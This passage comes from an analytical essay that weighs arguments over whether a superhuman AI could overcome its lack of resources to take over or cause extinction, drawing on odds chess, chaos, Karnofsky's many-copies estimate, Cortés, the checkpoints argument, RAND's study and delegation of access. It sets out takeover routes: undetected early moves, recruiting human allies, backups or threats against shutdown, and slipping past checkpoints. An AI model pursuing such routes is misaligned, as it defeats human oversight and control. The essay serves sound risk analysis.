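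The new versions did much better. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025), in March 2024 the grandmaster David Navara easily beat an ordinary Leela network that started without one of its knights. Nine months later Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost the same, lost to a specialised network. An earlier specialised network had won 14 of 18 longer games against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) compares this with three earlier matches at knight odds, in which another engine, Komodo Dragon, won three games and lost ten.

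Players at these events mostly played either blitz, in which each player has a few minutes for the whole game, or classical chess, in which each has an hour or more. In the table, "3+2" means three minutes each plus two seconds per move. Results are Leela's wins, draws and losses, except where the table gives only a score.

| Leela plays without | Opponent | Time | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|
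| Knight | David Navara, 2024 (ordinary network) | fast, mostly 3+2 | 2 wins, 2 draws, 6 losses |
| Knight | Awonder Liang, 2024 | fast, partly 3+2 | 6 wins, 7 draws, 1 loss |
| Knight | Aleksandr Lenderman, 2024 | 15+10 | 14 wins, 2 draws, 2 losses |
| Knight | Joel Benjamin, rated 2473, 2025 | 60+30 | 1 win, 5 draws, 2 losses |
| Knight | Fabiano Caruana, world no. 2, 2025 | 3+2 | 8.5 to 0.5 |
| Rook | Hikaru Nakamura, 2025 | 3+2 | 7 wins, 5 draws, 2 losses |
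| Rook | top-50 grandmasters, average 2714, 2025 | mostly 3+2 | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| Rook | 17 players, average 2166, 2025 | 90+30 | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| Queen (opponent lacks a knight) | Jeffery Xiong, over 2700 in blitz, 2026 | 3+1 | 14 to 20 |

The scores against Benjamin and Caruana come from Kaufman's posts in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, a discussion that includes Blass (2025). Nakamura had expected the missing rook to make more of a difference, since Leela had already beaten him 14 to 2 when giving only a knight. Kaufman (2025) reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that he lost again, even though he moved first in eight of the fourteen games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a prize challenge in which Xiong was the only player to come out ahead at his time limit. Grandmasters and international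 masters played more than 400 games at that limit, with an extra queen against an extra knight.

Having more time helps the humans a great deal. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) compares the classical games at rook odds with the blitz games. Leela performed like a player rated 2909 in blitz but only 2321 in classical chess, although it moved at blitz speed in both. Kaufman estimates that a classical match would be even against someone rated about 2400 if Leela gave a rook, and about 2600 if it gave a knight. In October, Blass (2025) wrote that the best humans, given an extra knight, would still beat Leela at classical speed. They still have to play accurately, however. In Jerusalem nobody beat Leela at rook odds with an accuracy score below 97 percent, and some players lost with scores above 90.

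These matches are good evidence that people misjudge how much skill can make up for. Kaufman remarked that when the project began two years earlier, nobody imagined the program would beat grandmasters by wide margins while starting without a rook. Titotal's victories were a poor measure of what a missing queen is worth, because a program designed for handicap games plays them far better than Stockfish does. But at each handicap, strong enough human players with enough time still beat the program, which supports titotal's more general claim that no amount of skill can overcome a large enough disadvantage.

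Nobody knows how far greater intelligence can make up for having fewer resources outside chess, and the game leaves out most of what would determine this. Chess players cannot add pieces to the board during a game, whereas a government with factories can keep building weapons and an AI with money can buy more computers. The developers of the odds bots also had a good model of how humans play and could correct their programs after defeats. By December 2025 the bots had played over a million games. An AI attempting a takeover would have no comparable record of attempts against whole civilisations, and it might not survive a failure.

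titotal himself lists several differences that would favour the more intelligent side, including secret information, new technology and the chance to turn opponents against each other. On the other side he counts the possibility that every army in the world would be fighting an AI that still depended on humans for its electricity. "It's somewhat hard to outthink a missile", he writes. One of his readers objected that this assumes someone has noticed the AI in time, and noticing a deception is itself a contest of intelligence. That is a serious objection. In odds chess both players can see from the first move that a game is under way and which pieces are missing. An AI that nobody suspected could use its early moves to reduce its handicap before its opponents knew they were playing.

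### What no intelligence can predict

Skill also has limits that come from physics. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, illustrates one with a simplified pinball machine. A ball bounces without friction among three round disks, each with a radius R of 2 centimetres, with gaps L of 5 centimetres between them. Suppose you know the ball's path except for a tiny sideways error. Because the disk is curved, two slightly different paths strike its surface at slightly different angles, and the rebound doubles the difference in angle. By the time the ball reaches the next disk, the error has grown by at least

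2L / R = (2 × 5) / 2 = 5.

After N bounces, the error is at least 5^N times its initial size. An initial error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, roughly the width of an atom, grows to at least 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, or about 2.4 centimetres, after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so you can't tell whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it. Measuring more finely can't solve this because, in quantum mechanics, fixing the ball's position more exactly makes its velocity less certain.

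Systems in which small errors grow exponentially like this are called chaotic, and better instruments extend predictions of them only slightly. If your initial error is a thousandth of a millimetre, you can predict the ball's path for about six bounces. Reducing the error ten-thousandfold, to the width of an atom, gets you only about six more. Heninger and Johnson argue in *Superintelligence is not omniscience* that chaos also limits prediction in systems people care about. Weather simulations, for example, become less accurate than historical averages after about ten days. They find it likely that chaos in the brain makes some important human behaviour unpredictable too, in which case even a superintelligence would struggle to manipulate a person precisely over a long period. They acknowledge that nobody has settled how far chaos governs the brain as a whole.

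Readers of their essay replied that an agent doesn't have to predict a system to achieve its goals. People cannot forecast next month's weather, but they build roofs that work in any weather. Expert pinball players, as AI Impacts itself observes, catch the ball on a flipper and aim it up a ramp that brings it back, so it rarely enters the part of the machine where nobody can predict its path. An agent can also watch what happens and keep correcting, as a driver does on a windy road. Chaos may even help the agent, because if small causes have large effects, a small push at the right moment can redirect the whole system.

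The reply is right about most goals, but correction requires continued access. One reader pointed out that a chaotic system stops doing what you wanted if you lose contact with it, and that other agents who can react faster can cancel out your attempts to steer it. Chaos is a problem for plans that an AI must start and then leave alone, such as a long chain of events passing through people it can no longer reach. A plan with frequent checks avoids that problem but requires continuing communication, which defenders can look for.

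### Many copies instead of one genius

The philanthropist Holden Karnofsky avoided the whole question of how much intelligence can achieve in his 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He wrote that the danger does not depend on "cognitive superpowers or superintelligence", because AIs with roughly human abilities would be enough if there were very many of them. Training an AI takes far more computation than running it. Karnofsky estimated that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. The estimate follows if training takes about 10³⁰ operations and one copy needs about 10¹⁴ operations a second, since a year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds:

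copies = 10³⁰ / (10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 320 million.

Karnofsky estimated that such a population would be over a thousand times the workforce of Google or Intel, over a hundred times the size of the American armed forces including reserves, and roughly 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, for example by trading, and spend it on running more copies. If they held property where they were safe from being shut down, they could recruit human allies, break into computer systems and develop weapons from there, without needing to defeat anyone immediately.

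This argument avoids the circularity of the word "superintelligence" because it rests on a number that anyone can recalculate. But it needs the copies to want the same thing and work well together. *Organizing Intelligence*, a 2026 economic model of firms that employ humans and machines, calls an AI "supercompetent" if it is better than every human in every productive domain, and "supercooperative" if the output per copy in a firm made up only of AIs grows without limit as the firm grows. An AI could have either property without the other. Three hundred million supercompetent workers who got in each other's way might achieve less than a much smaller number who worked well together. Copies of one model start with an advantage in cooperating because they share the same training, but they also share its flaws, so a trick that fools one copy may fool all of them.

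A critic on an effective altruism forum objected that Karnofsky and others treat the number and intelligence of researchers as the main limit on research. The number of academic articles published each year has risen more than a hundredfold in about seventy years, yet science does not seem to have sped up to match. New technology also requires factories, materials, data and practice. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from first design to large-scale production, and an American aircraft carrier took about ten years to build and fit out. The critic also pointed out that even if an AI had human allies, governments could freeze its money and blockade any territory it held. Vladimir Putin has far more power than an AI would start with, yet he has had great difficulty imposing his will on a neighbouring country.

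These examples count more against a quick victory than against an eventual one. If new weapons take ten years to develop, the AIs would have to stay in operation for ten years while people tried to stop them, which a large population that earned enough to support itself might manage. A commenter replied to the critic that a society of AIs would think and communicate faster than a human one, so ideas would also accumulate faster. He also mentioned that AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, replaced much laboratory work with computation. But the program learned partly from about 170,000 protein structures that people had determined by experiment over several decades, so the example gives some support to both sides.

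Some of Karnofsky's inputs look different now. Outside estimates put the largest training runs of 2025 below 10²⁷ operations. If a run of 10²⁷ operations produced a human-level system, the same calculation would give about 320,000 copies, comparable to the workforce of a large company rather than the population of a large country. Each copy may also take more computation to run than he assumed, because since late 2024 developers have released models that do much more computation on a problem before they answer. On the other hand, AI companies now own a great deal of hardware for serving customers, which they could use to run copies. His conclusion that the first human-level AI would arrive as many copies still seems right, but the number is uncertain by a factor of a thousand or more.

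AI systems now have easier access to human institutions. In 2022 a sceptic could reasonably ask how AIs would get inside offices and governments. AI Futures Project cites surveys in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and 51 percent of government employees used AI at least several times a week. It also notes contracts worth $800 million that the US Defense Department signed with four AI companies in 2025. The forum critic had wondered how an AI would learn to manage people, and ChatGPT now takes part in a few hundred million conversations a day. These figures show that people will consult AI widely and that AI systems no longer have to break into institutions to gain access. They don't show that people would obey AI or be unable to withdraw its access.

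### The conquest of Mexico

People who expect an AI to start from a weak position often cite conquests by small forces. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, argued in 2020 that the conquistadors were a precedent for AI takeover. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and sixteen horses. By August 1521 he had taken Tenochtitlan, the capital of an empire with several million subjects. His success had at least three causes, and the order of events helps to distinguish them.

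The Spaniards' first advantage was knowledge. They had steel weapons, guns and horses, and a generation's experience of conquest in the Caribbean, where they had learned to seize a ruler and govern through him. Through his interpreter Malintzin, an enslaved woman, Cortés learned which cities resented paying tribute to the empire. The emperor Moctezuma knew almost nothing about Spain. In November 1519 Cortés entered Tenochtitlan with his own men and several thousand warriors from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the empire, and soon took Moctezuma captive. Smallpox did not reach Mexico until the following year, so it played no part in these events.

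However, in June 1520 the people of Tenochtitlan rose and drove the Spaniards out, killing several hundred of them and many more of their allies. The rest survived largely because Tlaxcala took them in. Smallpox struck the city that autumn and killed a large part of its population, including Moctezuma's successor. When Cortés came back to besiege the city in 1521, he had about 900 Spaniards, thirteen small warships for the lake around it, and an army of local allies that historians estimate at 50,000 to 200,000.

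Knowledge and a few thousand allies were therefore enough for a coup but not for lasting control. The final victory came only after an epidemic and with a far larger coalition. The epidemic does not fully explain the victory, since it also killed many of Cortés's allies. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque took the rich port of Malacca in 1511 with about a thousand men and no epidemic, though he was capturing a city, not an empire. In both cases, the number of soldiers who landed would have been a poor predictor of the result.

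The Spaniards were no more intelligent than the people they conquered, so the case is evidence about knowledge and alliances but provides little direct evidence about intelligence. It does suggest how an AI might make up for having no army. The Tlaxcalans joined Cortés to defeat an enemy they already had, and could not foresee three centuries of Spanish rule. An AI could likewise look for allies among people who thought their quarrels with each other were more urgent than any danger from it. But Cortés could also count on ships, horses and fresh soldiers from Cuba and Spain, which the Mexica could not attack. An AI that runs in human data centres has its whole base within its opponents' reach until it can secure another.

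## Going through the obstacles one by one

An AI's dependence on human data centres is central to the checkpoints argument, which Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers from Montreal and Google put forward in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* in July 2023. They assume for the sake of argument that someone builds an AI better than humans at almost any cognitive task. They then ask what would have to happen before it could wipe out humanity, and find several points at which people could step in. They regard extinction by a rogue AI as possible but extremely unlikely, and conclude that it should not be a global priority alongside climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

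Part of their case comes from the history of life. Species drive others extinct by competing with them for resources, hunting them, or changing their environment. In the Late Devonian, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped cause a mass extinction that removed three-quarters of all species, many of them more intelligent than plants. This shows that a species doesn't need intelligence to cause extinctions, though great intelligence might still help.

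They argue that AI cannot yet threaten us in any of these ways. People supply AI with its energy, chips and networks, so a superintelligence would presumably want to preserve humanity, much as we have reason to preserve the plants that produce our oxygen. Machines would have to run the whole supply chain that Smith described before a superintelligence could do without us. Richards and colleagues expect that to take a long time because robotics advances much more slowly than software. An AI also cannot hunt us unless it controls weapons, and people decide how many data centres to build.

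They intend each checkpoint to serve as an alarm as well as a barrier. If governments began building autonomous weapons of mass destruction, for instance, everyone else would have a visible reason to object. They therefore expect people to know in advance when the danger is becoming credible. That expectation fails if an AI can get past a checkpoint unnoticed.

### The formal argument and the reply to it

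Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turned this reasoning into a formal argument. They also drew on the psychologist Steven Pinker, who wrote that the way to deal with an all-powerful malevolent computer is not to build one, and on Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. In 2016 Schmidt asked whether people wouldn't notice an AI trying to exterminate them and turn the computers off. (By 2023 he was warning of existential risk himself, mainly from malicious use.)

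The argument's premises are that a superintelligence would have to pass several checkpoints before it could threaten humanity, and that people have an opportunity to intervene at each one. Swoboda and colleagues list five checkpoints:

1. People decide whether to build a superintelligence.
2. They decide whether to give up control of the resources it needs.
3. A fully automated economy has to develop.
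4. People decide whether to give the AI access to weapons of mass destruction or biological warfare capabilities.
5. They can shut the AI down if it begins to pose a threat.

The conclusion is that humans can prevent an existential catastrophe by making the right decisions. But people who can stop something may fail to do so. The argument supports the claim that extinction is very unlikely only if people also recognise the checkpoints in time and act on them.

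The checkpoints don't all protect against the same outcome, either. An AI would need an automated economy to kill everyone and keep running, but not to take over. People could keep working in the mines and power stations under its control, as people in Mexico kept working under Spanish rule.

Swoboda and colleagues accept that deciding not to build a superintelligence is a promising checkpoint, but doubt that the other four would hold once one was built. They infer from Bostrom's definition that a superintelligence would be far better than us at planning, persuasion and manipulation, and conclude that it would probably find ways round the obstacles. This argument is stronger for some checkpoints than for others.

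On resources, they suggest that the AI could make money in financial markets and shape public opinion. It could buy electricity and chips with the money, but people would still be producing both. The example shows how an AI might get people to work for it, which could be enough for a takeover, but it does not support the authors' statement that the AI could acquire resources without human assistance.

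They say much less about the automated economy. They say that a superintelligence could manipulate existing economic and technological systems, but they don't explain how it would obtain robots able to replace miners, electricians and chip engineers. One possible route, which they don't describe, is for it to design the robots and pay people to build them. An assessor could then ask how long that would take and who might notice.

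They expect the AI to reach weapons by finding and exploiting unknown software flaws, so that nobody would have to grant it access. People can at least measure hacking ability. But even the best hacker cannot use a network to reach a machine that isn't connected to one, and we cannot learn from the definition of superintelligence how governments have wired their weapons.

On shutdown, the authors reply that a superintelligence would foresee attempts to switch it off and prepare for them, for example by storing backups in many places or by making threats. The foresight follows fairly directly from their definition, but the preparations don't, since the AI would have to copy itself to computers that were outside its developers' control and powerful enough to run it before anyone stopped it. They also suggest that the AI might become so embedded in power grids, banks and communications that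 switching it off would cause widespread disruption. That could happen with a much weaker AI if people built it into those systems themselves.

The reply therefore partly infers success from the definition, as some outcome arguments do, and partly names mechanisms that someone could investigate. Swoboda and colleagues were testing an argument that humanity can protect itself, and they could weaken it by showing only that the checkpoints might fail. That makes their partial reliance on the definition less of a fault. But a reader who wants to know whether the checkpoints would fail still needs evidence about each one.

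Richards and colleagues anticipate the objection that an AI could manipulate people into building power plants or deploying weapons for it. They reply that society should invest in AI literacy and in tools against manipulation, as it already does against phishing. They add that guessing at a superintelligence's tactics yields no concrete safeguards. That may be a good reason to study today's scams first, but it isn't a reason to think a superintelligence's manipulation would fail.

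Swoboda and colleagues are most persuasive about the decision to build a superintelligence, because there they rely on evidence rather than assumptions about its powers. To prevent one from being built, people must recognise that an AI is dangerous before they finish building it, and then cooperate to stop anyone from finishing it. But models have acquired abilities that their developers did not predict, and methods for explaining a model's inner workings can produce plausible but misleading explanations. When the Future of Life Institute published an open letter in 2023 calling for a six-month pause in AI development, no leading laboratory paused.

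One failed appeal is limited evidence, since the models of 2023 posed no immediate threat of takeover. Companies do sometimes hold back on their own. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns in late September 2026, and less than a day later launched personal agents that run on an existing model. The delay shows that a developer can recognise a problem and act on it, but one company's delay requires far less cooperation than a ban that every developer must obey.

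### RAND's three ways to cause extinction

RAND's study *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025, examined physical obstacles that the checkpoints argument barely mentions. Michael Vermeer led the study, working with an engineer and a mathematician. Their hypothesis, he wrote in Scientific American, was that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They thought humans were too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed to be wiped out. They then tried to disprove the hypothesis by examining nuclear war, pathogens and climate change.

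The wording of the hypothesis matters because it determines which claim an inconclusive result fails to refute. One convincing scenario would refute the team's hypothesis, but an inconclusive one does not. If the team had instead tried to refute the hypothesis that AI could cause extinction, the same inconclusive scenario would have failed to refute that claim. Three failures to find a convincing scenario also cannot prove that none exists.

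For nuclear war, the team supposed that an AI could somehow launch all of the world's 12,000-plus warheads. They concluded that some people would probably still survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter. The fires would put less ash into the air than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's finding that there was "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction" with nuclear weapons.

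The finding on pathogens was less reassuring. The researchers could not determine whether a pandemic started by AI was a likely extinction risk, but could not rule it out. Vermeer illustrates the difficulty of killing everyone with a disease that kills 99.99 percent of people. Out of a world population of about 8.2 billion,

survivors = 8.2 billion × (1 − 0.9999) = 820,000.

Vermeer writes that even a few thousand people could eventually revive the species, and this would leave well over a hundred times that many. The calculation also assumes that the disease reaches everybody. In practice, isolated communities would shut themselves off, and an AI would have to take further action against them. According to The Sociable, the team thinks the infrastructure AI currently depends on would almost certainly have stopped working by then.

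But 820,000 survivors spread evenly around the world would be much worse off than a city of that size. A country of ten million would have a thousand people left, many of them alone or without the skills to run a farm or a water supply. The RAND report makes part of this point when it warns that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe.

The third case came closest to refuting the hypothesis. The team found that ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, because people could move to places that remained habitable, even the poles. But industry could produce gases that warm the planet far more than carbon dioxide does, and enough of them would make the whole planet uninhabitable. The team called this a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of the hypothesis. They added that AI's role is unclear, since any actor would have to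 organise manufacturing on a huge scale and hide it from international monitoring.

Vermeer concludes that extinction would be very hard for an AI to achieve, though not impossible. That fairly reflects the many obstacles his team found. But someone who reads only the conclusion could miss that the team ruled out extinction in just one of the three cases, left another undecided, and found a physically possible means of extinction in the third.

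The researchers also listed four requirements for all three cases. An AI would need to aim to cause extinction, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep operating without human maintainers. They concluded that an AI lacking any one of these would fail. The first requirement is a motive, so it doesn't affect whether an AI that tried could succeed. Governments could watch for the other three. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create an AI that met all four, perhaps by accident.

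As the report acknowledges, assessing each method separately can miss the danger of combining them. A capable adversary might use several methods, and one could kill people who had survived another. Showing that each method alone would leave survivors therefore does not show that anyone would survive all of them together. The assessor would also have to examine the combinations, and their number grows quickly as methods are added to the list.

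### The reply to RAND

The Existential Risk Observatory objects that the three cases are not exhaustive. This is true of any such list, and psychologists have found that people underrate whatever an incomplete list leaves out. The Observatory also argues, more specifically, that the study used the wrong threshold, and it gives Rotterdam as an example. The bombing killed about 0.013 percent of the Dutch population, whereas RAND's example of a disease that would not cause extinction kills 99.99 percent of people, nearly 8,000 times as large a share. A huge range of attacks between these two would leave humanity alive but might force it to surrender.

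But the death toll at Rotterdam understates how hard it was to force the surrender. Germany had invaded four days earlier, its troops were already fighting inside the city, and its commanders threatened to bomb Utrecht next. So few deaths were enough because the Dutch commander-in-chief, General Henri Winkelman, believed that many more would follow. An AI would need a comparable means of making threats, so the requirement that it control physical systems is relevant to forcing a surrender as well as to causing extinction.

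The requirement to operate without human maintainers, one of RAND's four, is different because an AI would not have to meet it before taking over. Once in control, the AI would be in no hurry, so it would have time to build its own maintenance robots with human labour, if it wanted them. It would only have to meet the requirement before humans went extinct.

The Observatory also thought the full report gave more cause for concern than Vermeer's article. It pointed out that the researchers regarded two ways AI might cause a nuclear war as serious risks, and dismissed them only because they did not expect a nuclear winter to kill everyone. It questioned their view that a pathogen attack would require widespread, generally capable robots, since an AI might hire or persuade people to help.

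One commenter defended RAND. He accepted that nobody can reason as a superhuman entity would, but argued that a rogue AI would still have only a limited set of tools for causing mass extinction. He suggested that critics who call RAND's list incomplete should start by naming a strategy it omits. He also thought the Observatory had unfairly changed the standard, since RAND had deliberately limited its question to extinction.

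His demand is reasonable if the critic wants to show that extinction is likely, because an unlisted method can be possible without being probable. But the critic does not need an example to point out that three cases cannot establish a claim about every scenario. Critics may also have good reason not to publish a new method of mass killing. The Observatory did name a kind of route that RAND had left out, taking control first and causing extinction later. The commenter was right that this changes the question, but people worried about takeover care more about the new question.

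### Access that people hand over

The checkpoints argument and the RAND study both describe access to important systems mainly as something an AI would have to obtain. *Takeover Not Required*, a 2025 essay in a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) series of personal opinion pieces, predicts that people will hand over this access because each new connection will save money or lives. By its account, superintelligent AI will end up running much of the economy and infrastructure without any hostile act.

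In 2016, Google used DeepMind's AI to cut the energy needed to cool its servers by 40 percent. Once a company has made such a saving, it treats the lower cost as normal and builds its next systems around the AI. Early safety researchers debated how strictly developers would isolate a powerful AI, and some imagined a machine connected to the world only through a supervised text channel. Developers instead let their models write and run code, and businesses rushed to connect them to tools and databases.

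The author infers that the first AI able to threaten humanity will probably already be running many important systems, since people give the most work to the most capable AI. This seems likely for an AI that has been on sale for some time. But a developer may be testing a more powerful system than any it has released, and that system could become dangerous while still in the laboratory.

Competition also puts firms that keep human oversight at a disadvantage. In the essay's example, two investment firms use equally good AIs to trade shares. One firm's staff study each recommendation before acting on it, while the other firm follows its AI blindly. If the AI reliably outperforms human traders, the ​careless firm can make hundreds or thousands more trades a day and will earn much more.

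That result depends on the assumption that the AI is reliable. A firm that checks too little can also ruin itself. In August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital lost about $440 million in 45 minutes because of faulty trading software. Regulators can remove much of the advantage of carelessness by requiring all firms to keep the same safeguards. Competition pushes firms to cut oversight, but how much they keep depends on the rules and on how often the AI makes costly mistakes.

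The author expects the last safeguard, switching the AI off, to become harder to use as people rely on AI more. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the American government considered cutting off electricity nationwide for two minutes as a tribute. Critics said this would cost tens of millions of dollars and endanger lives, so Americans were instead asked to dim their lights for one minute. Later power failures showed these fears were reasonable. The New York blackout of 2003 contributed to as many as 90 deaths, and some 700 people died when the Texas grid failed in 2021. Similarly, if a hospital saved 200 lives a week with AI and 100 without it, switching off the AI would look like killing 100 patients a week.

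A tribute is a poor test of how people respond to danger, as the author partly concedes. Within hours of the first attack on 11 September 2001, American authorities ordered all of the roughly 4,500 civil aircraft in the country's airspace to land. In early 2020 governments closed schools, businesses and borders at enormous cost to slow a pandemic. In both cases most people could see the danger, and officials already had the power to act. The evidence against a suspected AI might be ambiguous, and the author doubts that anyone knows what would happen if an American president ordered every AI laboratory to shut down. The comparison suggests that governments could make a shutdown more realistic by deciding in advance who may order it and on what evidence.

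The essay mainly criticises sceptics for confusing what people could do with what they will probably do. Hackers could all choose to leave a bank alone, but no security consultant would advise the bank to rely on that. The checkpoints argument is missing a step because it concludes only that humans are able to intervene, not that they probably will. The author's own prediction that people will keep handing over control needs evidence about human behaviour too.

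In September 2026 Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals", according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026). In *Meta launches Muse AI assistant*, Albergotti (2026) likens it to a computer on Meta's servers that can control a user's email, calendar or health information on command. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada, roughly one in forty inhabitants, set up accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). OpenAI's competing agents, called Dots, are always on, and each has its own cloud computer. In *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, Forlini (2026) reported that OpenAI made them available to more of its users in December.

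These figures show that millions of people will quickly let an AI act on their behalf. They count accounts, so they don't measure how much access each person granted or how many people still use the service. Letting an AI control an inbox also falls far short of letting it control a power station. And users keep some safeguards. *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* (Schenck, 2026) explains that Muse plans a task itself but carries out the plan only with authorisation, while a separate agent called Sentinel helps to prevent actions the user has not approved.

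An agent like Muse already has access to its user's email, so an assessor no longer needs to ask how an AI could break in. The obstacle now is that the user or Sentinel might catch a harmful action. Because Muse runs on Meta's servers, the company could presumably disable every copy at once, but an intruder who gained control of those servers might reach millions of accounts at once.

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists abilities that AI would need to improve greatly before it could cause a loss of control, including long-term planning, hiding its actions, evading oversight, resisting shutdown and gaining access to real-world systems. Access differs from the rest because people can grant it without the AI becoming more capable. An assessor who counts lack of access as an obstacle should therefore say whether people are keeping the AI out or haven't connected it yet. If they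 haven't connected it yet, the obstacle could disappear within months.

People do not hand over every task that a machine could do faster. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The RAND report nevertheless lists deliberately integrating AI into nuclear decision-making as one way AI could lead to the use of these weapons in the near future. People will probably delegate different amounts of control over an office calendar, an electricity grid and a missile, so evidence about one is weak evidence about the others.

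### Looking for safeguards that could fail

A list of obstacles can also serve as a warning. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) borrow failure-mode analysis from engineering, where people ask how each part of a system could fail and what would happen next. They ask which safeguards would have to fail before AI could cause human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, or permanent disempowerment, in which people lose meaningful influence over the future and any realistic way to regain it.

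In one of their pathways, an AI-related hazard has real effects, the effects spread, attempts to stop them fail, civilisation suffers a catastrophe, and the survivors cannot recover. In another, which needs no disaster, people transfer important decisions to AI, gradually lose the ability to challenge or revise them, and finally lose the means to take back the power to make them. This second pathway resembles the prediction in MIRI's essay, but Sienicki and Sienicki stress that delegation alone is not disempowerment, since people may keep the right to change the arrangement and the institutions needed to do so.

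They are looking for danger, but they hold claims of danger to the same standard RAND might. They write that each arrow in a pathway "requires a separate empirical or theoretical argument", and that evidence for one step does not automatically support the whole. For instance, showing that AI could disrupt the global economy would not show that civilisation could never recover. They present no complete, demonstrated route to extinction and do not estimate how likely one is.

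For an AI acting on its own, Sienicki and Sienicki examine its capability, its autonomy, its access to the outside world, how long it can keep an activity going, and how well it adapts to opponents. RAND's four requirements must all be met, but an AI could fall short on one of these factors and still cause harm. An AI with little autonomy could help a malicious person, and a single brief action could have lasting consequences. The lists differ partly because RAND asked what a deliberate attempt at extinction would require, while Sienicki and Sienicki include misuse, accidents and a slow loss of control.

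Dependence between people and AI can be listed as either an obstacle to takeover or a danger. Richards and colleagues count AI's dependence on people to run its power stations as a protection. Sienicki and Sienicki count people's growing dependence on AI as a danger, because it may leave them with fewer ways to intervene. Both kinds of dependence can increase at the same time. In a conflict, the side that could manage longer without the other would have the advantage, and that depends on details such as whether a grid operator can still run the grid by hand.

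Sienicki and Sienicki express the general problem as a gap between what AI can do and what people can control:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t).

C_AI(t) is the consequential capabilities of AI at time t, and C_control(t) is the combined ability of developers, institutions and governments to monitor, restrain and interrupt it. They admit that nobody has a common unit for the two, so nobody can subtract one from the other. Even a widening gap between them would not prove that existing safeguards were inadequate, and a constant gap might already be unsafe.

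They also show which dangers a study of catastrophes leaves out. Let C be a civilisation-scale catastrophe involving AI, E any of their three permanent outcomes, and Q the chance of avoiding all three if the catastrophe happens. Then

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C).

Suppose, for illustration, that a catastrophe has a 10 percent chance of happening, that humanity has a 90 percent chance of avoiding a permanent loss if it does, and that the chance of a permanent loss without any catastrophe is 2 percent. The total chance of a permanent loss is then 3 percent, of which the catastrophe contributes 1 percentage point. Preventing every such catastrophe would still leave two-thirds of the risk. Sienicki and Sienicki give no values, and they warn against multiplying the separate chances of avoiding extinction, collapse and disempowerment to get the chance of avoiding all three, because the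 outcomes may not be independent.

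## Multiplying probabilities across the steps

An assessor who has listed what an AI would have to do can estimate the probability of each step and multiply them. The calculation is simple, but people tend to overestimate the probability of a detailed story and underestimate that of an event they have split into many stages. Writers on AI takeover accuse one another of both mistakes.

### Detail persuades, but it lowers probability

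According to the conjunction rule, the chance that two things both happen cannot exceed the chance of either one alone:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

The probability that A and B both happen can't be higher than the probability that A happens, because every case in which both happen is also a case in which A happens. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed how readily people break this rule. They described a woman called Linda, who was 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and who as a student had cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. About 85 percent chose the feminist bank teller, even though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

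Tversky and Kahneman changed "a bank teller" to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", in case students had taken the original to mean one who was not a feminist. In a new group, 57 percent still rated the feminist bank teller as more probable. When students could win $10 by betting on one of the descriptions, 56 percent made the worse bet. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36 percent made the mistake.

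Experts made this mistake too. Practising doctors usually judged a patient more likely to have both an unusual symptom and a typical one than to have the unusual symptom at all. In 1980, 72 percent of another group thought that if the tennis champion Björn Borg reached the next Wimbledon final, he was more likely to lose the first set and win the match than to lose the first set.

Tversky and Kahneman explained that people judge a description by how well it fits the picture in their minds, and that a specific case can be easier to imagine than a general one. Yudkowsky and Soares's story about Sable is easier to imagine than a bare statement that an AI might take over, because it includes stolen weights, laboratories and a pandemic. But each of these details also excludes takeovers that would happen differently. A reader may reasonably become more worried if the story describes a danger they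 had not thought of, but they should then raise the probability of takeover in general, and keep it above the probability of Sable's particular takeover.

### Donald Trump's six stages

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He listed six stages that Trump would have to get through and gave him at best a 50 percent chance at each, so that

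P(nomination) = 0.5⁶ ≈ 0.016.

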